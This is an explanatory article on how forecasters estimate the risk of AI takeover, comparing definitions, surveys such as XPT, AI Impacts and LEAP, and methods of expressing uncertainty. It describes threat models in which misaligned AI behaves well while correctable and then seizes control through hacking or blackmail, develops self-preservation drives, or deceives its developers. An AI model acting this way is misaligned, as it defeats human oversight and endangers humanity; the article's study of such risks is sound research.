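# Is AI Takeover a Serious Concern? How and Why Forecasters Disagree

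## What counts as an AI takeover, and who makes forecasts about it

Forecasters who follow the same trends in artificial intelligence (AI) put the chance that it will cause a catastrophe this century at anywhere from about one in a thousand to one in four or higher. Some, including leading figures at the research group Epoch AI and the founders of the company Mechanize, think a violent takeover by AI systems is unlikely, while others put the chance of a takeover in the next ten years alone at about one in three. People with low estimates are usually called "sceptics" and people with high ones "the concerned", though neither label implies who is right. The estimates differ partly because forecasters disagree about the future and partly because they use the same words for different events.

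### Violent takeover and gradual disempowerment

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control over humanity's future against human wishes. A takeover counts as violent if it happens by force or other unlawful means, so a bloodless coup that relied on hacking and blackmail would qualify. Most such scenarios begin with misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In a common version, the system behaves well while people can still correct it, then abruptly tries to take control once it is likely to succeed.

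Gradual disempowerment is the slower case, in which humans lose economic and political influence to AI step by step, without any seizure of power and without any AI system needing to plot it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people fairly well today because people vote and choose what to buy, and because almost nothing runs without human work. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If firms replace workers with AI, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that resist the change lose out to their competitors.

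Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, but their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own goals. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption. A forecaster who expects progress to stall therefore has reason to doubt both gradual and sudden takeover.

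Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, distinguishes AI takeovers by whether humans consent and pays less attention to speed. In what he calls violent disempowerment, AIs take power by force. He considers this morally bad and writes that it would be a terrible tragedy, though he predicts peaceful coexistence. In peaceful disempowerment, humans willingly transfer power through legal and economic processes. AIs obtain legal rights, trade with people and take over the running of society because people hire them to do it. Barnett thinks this would probably be good, or at least neutral. He finds the phrase "AI takeover" ambiguous because it brings a violent revolution to mind, but its literal meaning also covers the peaceful case.

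Barnett does not judge outcomes only by whether they are lawful. When asked about AIs that legally buy up farmland for other uses until large numbers of people can no longer provide for themselves, he replied that he would consider mass destitution and death bad whoever caused them. He thinks this outcome is unlikely because he expects automation to create so much wealth that welfare payments, charity, dividends, family support and jobs in which customers prefer a human would keep most people well off. The scenario is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, so the two sides disagree mainly about how likely it is. They disagree about values when it comes to relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but no longer decide anything important. Kulveit and colleagues consider that a catastrophe, while Barnett may consider it a success.

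The phrase "against human wishes" also leaves it unclear what counts as a takeover, because people may agree to every step of a gradual process and still end up with an outcome that hardly anyone wanted.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Forecasters need a threshold to score a question, even when it is about extinction, which seems the simplest outcome to define. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which collects predictions from experts and skilled forecasters, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Rose Hadshar has written about. The organisers counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction, and the death of more than 10% of humans within five years as a catastrophe.

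Existential catastrophe is a wider category. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the definitions and finds extinction alone too narrow, because some outcomes with survivors, such as a permanent totalitarian regime, seem similarly bad. Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Nick Bostrom's older definition is nearly the same. Greaves points out that if a worldwide dictatorship had a 1% chance of falling, the best possible future could still happen, so on a literal reading humanity would have lost none of its potential. She prefers to ask whether an event removes a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability.

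Her survey also implies that if AI replaced humans as the dominant kind of being on Earth, this would not necessarily be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors were intelligent and sentient, or created many other beings with good lives. Under definitions like these, two people can agree on everything that will happen and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

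Forecasting organisations need a definition that a judge could check. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), which reports an experiment FRI ran in 2023, defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse means that world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years, starting before 2100. FRI's researchers had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but could not find satisfactory criteria for lost potential.

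FRI's definition is precise, but it excludes many takeovers. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that it covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI. He expects that after a typical takeover the economy would grow massively and whoever held power would keep some humans around, so neither condition for collapse would be met.

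The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked participants when AI would "displace" humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power relative to humans as humans had over other species in 2023. This definition is closer to loss of control, but it includes futures in which people gladly defer to AI advisers. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* acknowledges that its definition of takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

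### What a probability means when the event can happen only once

A forecaster who gives AI takeover a 10% chance is stating how strongly she believes it will happen. She would be as willing to bet on a takeover as on drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten balls. Her 10% can't be a long-run frequency, like a coin's frequency of heads, because the future of humanity doesn't have one.

One can still test a forecaster's probabilities across many events. If she gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, about ten of them should happen, and forecasting tournaments score people on this principle. Superforecasters are generalists who have been among the most accurate in such tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within a few years.

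A forecast about 2100 provides a much weaker test. In FRI's 2023 experiment, the median sceptic ended with a 0.12% probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant with 20%. If no catastrophe happens, the sceptics will have given that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the concerned participants 80%. An observer who began evenly split between the two forecasts would then favour the sceptics' by only about 56 to 44.

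Journalists and researchers often use the shorthand p(doom) for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe, often without a definition or a date. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the figure at 10% to 20%, told CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess."

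Forecasters usually start with a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before, and then adjust it. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected candidate base rates for catastrophe from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that outdoes people at most intellectual work. He knew of no earlier attempt, which he attributes largely to the lack of any real precedent. The estimate can depend heavily on the choice of comparison. Past inventions that people feared would end the world suggest a very low number, while past meetings between a more and a less capable species suggest a much higher one.

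It also helps to ask whether an estimate is conditional. An unconditional estimate gives the chance of an event, all things considered, while a conditional one gives its chance if something else turns out to be true. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the relation with a concerned participant who puts 25% on existential catastrophe by 2100. She also identifies a crux, a question whose answer would change her estimate, and gives it a 20% chance of resolving "yes". A "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Her unconditional figure is the weighted average of the two:

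0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

People can give low unconditional probabilities for very different reasons. Of three people who think extinction by 2032 is almost impossible, one may doubt that AGI will exist by then, another may expect AGI but think misaligned systems would fail to take over, and a third may think a successful takeover would leave survivors. If AGI did arrive in 2030, the first might become very worried and the other two might not.

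### How a definition changes the number

In a 2026 online exchange, a commenter writing as Buck put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. Buck mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 9% chance of a takeover in the next ten years that leads to extinction.

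That 9% is the chance that AI systems take over in the coming decade and that the takeover causes human extinction within 300 years, the period Greenblatt's 25% covers. It is not the chance of extinction within ten years. Greenblatt also writes in his notes that he expects about half of the people now alive to die if a takeover happens. Combined with Buck's 35%, this implies that about 17.5% of them would die in expectation. The same estimates therefore give 35%, 17.5% or 9%, depending on whether the question is about control, deaths or extinction.

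Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, and his 25% is a sum of guesses. The largest part, about 15 percentage points, comes from industrial expansion, in which AI systems build so much so fast that the Earth becomes unlivable. He thinks even a slight motive to spare people would often prevent this, since keeping them alive would take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Another 5 points or so come from killing during the takeover itself, and about 4 from AIs that actively want people dead. One reader replied that the chance of AIs caring "even a little bit" was no more than 10% to 15%, which would push the total far higher. If extinction followed takeover 90% of the time, Buck's 35% chance of takeover would imply about a 32% chance of extinction. If it followed 10% of the time, the chance would be 3.5%. Greenblatt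 doubts that this difference should change what most people do about the risk, because humans would lose control of the future either way.

His definition of takeover also excludes the kind of peaceful transfer Barnett hopes for. It requires egregiously misaligned AIs to seize effectively all power by some means other than payment or trade in which they largely keep their side of the deals. Buck gave no separate definition, so the multiplication is valid only if both men had the same event in mind.

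| Outcome | Extinction | Existential catastrophe for Rosenberg and colleagues | Takeover for Redwood Research | Loss of humanity's potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AIs seize power and everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on most views |
| Misaligned AIs seize power, many people survive and the economy grows | No | No | Yes | Yes, on most views |
| People trade power away lawfully and live in comfort | No | No | No | Disputed |

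The outcome in the middle row probably causes a lot of confusion. A forecaster who considers it the most likely result of advanced AI could honestly report both a high chance of takeover and a low chance of existential catastrophe in FRI's sense.

### Who makes the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute assembles panels of experts and skilled forecasters and publishes their probability estimates on AI, biological weapons and nuclear risk. *Introducing LEAP* presents one of its current projects, a three-year survey called LEAP that repeatedly asks the same panel about AI progress.

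Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can forecast questions that have written rules for deciding the answer. It publishes the combined prediction. The AI Futures Project produces detailed scenarios, the best known of which is *AI 2027*, and its members publish probability ranges for when AI will reach various levels of ability.

Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that gathers data on what drives AI progress, what current systems can do and how they affect the economy. Its mission statement, *Making sense of AI*, promises neutrality towards any specific agenda. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), formerly ARC Evals, tests whether the most advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. Together, the two groups supply much of the evidence that other people use to make forecasts.

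Mechanize sells reinforcement learning environments to leading AI laboratories, according to Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview with the company's chief of staff. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. Mechanize does not sell forecasts, but it is in this list because its founders came from Epoch AI and have argued publicly that a violent takeover is unlikely.

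## What surveys and forecasting tournaments report

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, tested whether experts and superforecasters would come to agree about the largest risks to humanity if they argued for long enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says the experts came from various fields relevant to those risks. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts.

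The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage they worked in mixed teams, and in the fourth they could read another team's reasoning before making their final forecasts. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy. Participants gained by writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave them a reason to share good arguments.

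The median superforecaster's final forecast was a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among AI experts was 3%, about eight times as high. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the superforecasters' median was 2.13% and the experts' was 12%. Both groups therefore thought that such a catastrophe would probably not cause extinction.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, an outside account of the results, describes the hope that combining experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill with team competition and money would produce a consensus. Months of debate did not produce one. Participants read each other's arguments and had a financial reason to take them seriously, but they still disagreed by a factor of eight, so a simple lack of information is a poor explanation of the gap. The organisers investigated the disagreement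 further in a 2023 follow-up study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so neither is an obvious choice to defer to.

The XPT figures are also old. Participants made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

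### More recent forecasts from experts

Newer numbers come from the institute's LEAP panel. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe with the same threshold of 10% of humanity, under two assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

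| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are conditional estimates, and an overall figure also needs the probability of each scenario. In an earlier wave, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario between them. If the risk in the moderate scenario lies somewhere between the other two, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 has these limits:

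Lowest: 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2% ≈ 3.8%

Highest: 0.72 × 10% + 0.28 × 2% ≈ 7.8%

The calculation is rough because it mixes medians with averages and combines answers from different waves. One reader of the earlier results has also argued that the institute may have misreported the answers about the three scenarios. Still, the calculation suggests that the typical expert on the panel would give an estimate well above the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% and somewhat below the XPT experts' 12%.

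The panel gave much higher probabilities to smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Some forecasters expected such events to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. This helps explain how someone can expect serious harm from AI and still give a low probability of global catastrophe.

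### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research organisation whose lead researcher is Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016. For each survey, it writes to thousands of people who have published at leading AI conferences and asks for their opinions once, without any debate.

A 2023 survey contacted about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took part. Its best-known question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

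The other respondents answered one of two variants, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* sets out. One added a limit of 100 years, and its median was also 5%. The other asked about disasters caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and its median was 10%. Those are only some of the disasters AI could cause, so nobody can consistently give them a higher probability than AI disasters in general. AI Impacts assigned the variants at random, so the difference probably comes from the wording. Describing how things could go wrong seems to make the outcome feel more likely.

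AI Impacts ran its most recent survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. The team removed people it had invited by mistake and analysed 1,580 responses. On the general question, the median answer was now 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three variants, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%.

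The median doubled, but the mean on the same question rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump when a fairly small group moves from one to the other. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. In 2024, just over half did. Concern may have grown, but the doubling of the median exaggerates any increase.

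Researchers can give substantial probabilities to extinction or disempowerment without favouring slower development. When the 2024 survey asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. They also worried more about other problems. Some 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. These results are compatible, because a person can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about things she considers certain.

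### Objections to the questions and the sample

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He would have preferred careful analysis of each risk and doubted that most respondents had done any.

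The objection about assumptions is fair for some of the questions, but the three variants described above make no such assumption, so someone who thinks superhuman AI will never exist could answer 0%. The broader complaint, that asking about extinction makes it seem plausible, is harder to dismiss given the strange result for loss of control. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, made the related point that the questions did not specify how extinction would happen or what the hypothetical AI could do.

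Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. In the FAQ, she adds that people used to claim nobody working in AI was worried, and that even rough guesses can refute this. She agrees that the answers are unreliable as forecasts. This defence works, but it doesn't justify the way newspapers tend to use the numbers, because the survey is much better evidence that many AI researchers take the risk seriously than that the risk is 10%.

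Framing also affects answers to questions about timelines. In the 2024 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% date of 2098. The two events are not identical, but 56 years is a large gap for events that sound so similar.

The most extreme example concerns the format of the answer. The XPT's organisers gave one group of respondents examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for probabilities in the form "1 in X". Estimates of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of almost a million, according to the AI Impacts FAQ. Grace doubts that this undermines her results. She argues that someone who meant a tiny fraction of 1% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not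 5. She also notes that she knows of only one observation of the effect. The result still shows that some people have no stable number in mind for an event this unusual, and that the format of a question can partly determine their answer.

Critics also worry about who chooses to answer. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered what would happen if people concerned about the risk were three times as likely to respond as everyone else. If the true share of concerned researchers is p, their share among respondents would be:

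3p / (3p + (1 − p))

About 40% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If researchers with that view were three times as likely to respond as others, the true share would be about 18%, which Christiano rounds to 20%. The same calculation lowers the 51% from the 2024 survey to about 26%. Correcting for a bias of this size would put the median well below 10%, but about a quarter of AI researchers would still give at least a 10% chance.

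Grace gives several reasons to think the true bias is smaller. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as the whole group. These people are unlikely to have joined out of concern about extinction, so activists are unlikely to be responsible for the median.

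The survey's 5% median includes answers from respondents who "can't remember thinking about this", and it would be strange to treat those answers as expert forecasts. These respondents know a great deal about machine learning, but that may not help much with a question that also involves politics, war and economics.

Other biases could have lowered the surveys' estimates. Researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey, so the 2024 sample probably contains too few of them. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023, and those who did respond gave higher median estimates of the probability of extinction or disempowerment.

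### Two views of what AI is

These surveys give little evidence about why researchers disagree. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out by asking 111 AI experts how strongly they agreed with nine statements, but did not ask them for probabilities. About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

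The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

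Many respondents did not fit into either cluster. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they put the risk at 1% and often met people who put it at 50%.

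Field also found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with AI safety research. Only 21% of all respondents said they had at least a fair knowledge of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% thought we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the arguments.

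The evidence for Field's explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Causation may also run the other way, since people who find the subject unconvincing have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship where Field did the work, and safety researchers both know the terms and worry about the risk, so even ten or so of them could strengthen the correlation. The XPT results also fit his explanation poorly, because the superforecasters spent months hearing the arguments and stayed sceptical.

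Field ran his own small persuasion experiment. Each participant read one of four texts, one of which was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk, and then rated the statements again. Opinions barely changed, but only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

### The estimates side by side

Metaculus offers a third kind of estimate, from volunteers who can revise their forecasts at any time. In March 2026, they put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 5%, with AI contributing roughly 3 of those 5 percentage points.

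| Who answered | When | Event | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| XPT experts on AI | June–October 2022 | Same | 2100 | Median 3% |
| XPT superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2.13% |
| XPT experts on AI | June–October 2022 | Same | 2100 | Median 12% |
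| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | Same | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years, if progress is slow | 2100 | Median 2% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Same, if progress is rapid | 2100 | Median 10% |
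| Metaculus forecasters | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI | 2100 | About 3% |
| 111 AI experts surveyed by Field | Published 2025 | "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | None | 43% agree |

Most pairs of rows differ in several ways. The AI Impacts median for 2024 is about 26 times the XPT superforecasters' figure for extinction, but the AI Impacts question also includes disempowerment, has no deadline and was put to different people two years later. Two comparisons are easier to interpret. The XPT superforecasters and experts answered identical questions at the same time, so the eightfold gap on extinction comes from differences between the two groups. The same LEAP experts answered for both scenarios, so the fivefold gap between the scenarios comes from the assumed speed of progress.

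Survey results depend heavily on who is recruited. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public Harvard event about AI risk gave a median answer of around 50% to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. The wording and date also differed, but most of the gap from the researchers' 5% probably comes from who attends such an event. A February 2026 survey of leaders in AI safety, who have chosen to work on the problem for a living, found a median of 25%.

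The threshold can make an equally large difference. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome between 2025 and 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in financial losses. The XPT threshold was 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million deaths, so these estimates are less alarming than they first appear next to those in the table.

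Averaging the table's figures into one best estimate would therefore make little sense, but the table does support some weaker conclusions. Large groups of informed people, recruited in different ways, do not treat the risk as zero. People selected for their forecasting record gave lower numbers than the specialists they debated.

Waiting to see which forecasters score best can't settle the matter either. Suppose a tournament uses the common logarithmic rule and a forecaster gives extinction a probability of p. If humanity survives, her score is log(1 − p), which is highest when p is zero. If humanity dies out, nobody is left to score her. A forecaster who cares only about her score should therefore answer 0% whatever she believes. Rewarding persuasion, as the XPT did, avoids part of this problem, but a persuasive argument can still be wrong. Catastrophes that leave survivors are easier to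 score in principle, though the forecasters would have to wait decades.

### Whether one number can express this much ignorance

Asking forecasters for a single probability may itself be a problem. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that doing so conflates randomness with ignorance. He asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Based on the visible sides, one might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But the hidden sides could have anywhere from zero to three stars, so the actual chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 2/3.

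Lohn uses a branch of mathematics known as Dempster–Shafer theory to keep these numbers apart. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence for a claim, here 1/6. "Plausibility" is whatever remains after subtracting the evidence against it, here 4/6. The gap between the two is ignorance. For AI, he would describe a person's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). He converts them into a probability by leaving ignorance out:

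p = C / (C + N)

A 25% probability can then stand for very different states of mind, which a policymaker who hears only that number cannot tell apart. Someone with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0 thinks she knows everything relevant and finds catastrophe fairly unlikely. Someone with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996 has almost no evidence either way, and for her the plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7%.

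Lohn applies this to the sceptical and concerned groups in the 2023 follow-up study, whose starting estimates were about 0.1% and 25%. He shows that both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The sceptics' numbers might be C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, and the concerned group's C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998. The 250-fold difference would then come entirely from how strong each group thought the case against catastrophe was.

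This result depends heavily on the conversion formula. Another simple rule is to divide the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, so that p = C + I/2. With the same numbers, the sceptics' probability becomes about 25% and the concerned group's about 50%, so the gap shrinks from 250-fold to twofold. Lohn presents the example only as a mathematical possibility, and nobody knows whether forecasters use either rule to turn ignorance into probabilities.

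Combining several people's views raises a similar difficulty. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are undecided about the rest, their combined belief rises to 32%, because each adds some evidence for catastrophe and neither adds any against it. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2%, because each now adds strong independent evidence against catastrophe. But AI forecasters mostly read the same papers and watch the same systems, so their evidence is not independent. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for such cases, which gives about 17% if neither expert is undecided about anything. He acknowledges as an important shortcoming that the choice of method can lead to strange and varied results.

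A range from 0.1% to 99.7% is also hard to act on. A funder deciding how much to spend on AI safety has to weigh catastrophe against other problems, and could use this range to justify almost any budget. The funder could adopt a further rule, such as preparing for the worst plausible case, but too many disasters are plausible in this sense for any budget to cover them all.

Lohn's advice is more modest than his title suggests. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers would help interpret the XPT forecasts. A superforecaster might give 0.38% because she has good reasons to think AI systems could not wipe out humanity, or because she gives every unprecedented disaster a low probability until she sees evidence for a higher one. New evidence of AI systems deceiving their developers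 should probably change her forecast more in the second case.

Ordinary probabilities can also express part of this if forecasters name their cruxes and say how much each answer would change their estimates. This is useful in practice because some of the answers may be known within a few years. Lohn accepts that belief and plausibility might prove less accurate than probabilities, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities. He had not yet seen anyone apply belief and plausibility to AI risk.

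## How well the forecasters have predicted AI progress so far

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but the people who made such forecasts in the 2022 tournament also answered questions about the next few years. If one side had predicted AI progress much better than the other, its estimate of takeover might deserve more weight. So far, both superforecasters and specialists have underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, while the best-known fast scenario predicted too much too soon. These errors are a good reason to change one's mind about the speed of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to do so about takeover.

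### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. Four of the outcomes were AI results that surprised both groups. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU asks multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The fourth question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

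| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts' picture of AI by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But they aren't independent, because the same burst of progress in language models probably contributed to all of them. Someone who treats them as a single surprise should favour the experts by perhaps 3 to 1. Even the experts gave each result less than a 50% chance.

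Both groups expected the inputs to AI to grow slowly, which probably explains part of the error. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with the assumptions in Epoch AI's model of AI timelines. Epoch assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow by 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters forecast growth of 6% to 11%, and the experts 6% to 20%. Over five years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 1.7, while growth of 34% multiplies it by 4.3. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million, which was below Epoch's estimate of $60 million for 2023.

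The experts' lead disappears when the other questions are included. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. They predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. So specialists may expect more from technology in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

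Two crude rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, also did better than the individual forecasters. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that move slowly, so expecting little to happen earned good scores. Critics think this same habit misleads the superforecasters about AI.

The institute then checked whether more accurate participants gave different estimates of existential risk. It sorted participants into quarters by their short-term accuracy and compared their views on risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is the most direct evidence available on the question, and neither side can use it to claim that better forecasters agree with them. The test is still weak because the accuracy scores cover hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so it doesn't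 show whether the people who were right about AI in particular were more worried.

### What the LEAP panel has added

LEAP, the institute's three-year survey, should eventually provide a much longer record. Each month it surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, with a sample of the public for comparison. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts were for much less progress than the leaders of AI companies were predicting.

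Some LEAP questions have no objective answer, so the panel will settle them by a later vote. In one such question, panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid progress) at the end of 2030. In its early results, the Forecasting Research Institute mistakenly reported these predictions as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, and it revised its wording after readers objected. The 23% for rapid progress is therefore only a rough guide to how likely the experts thought it was.

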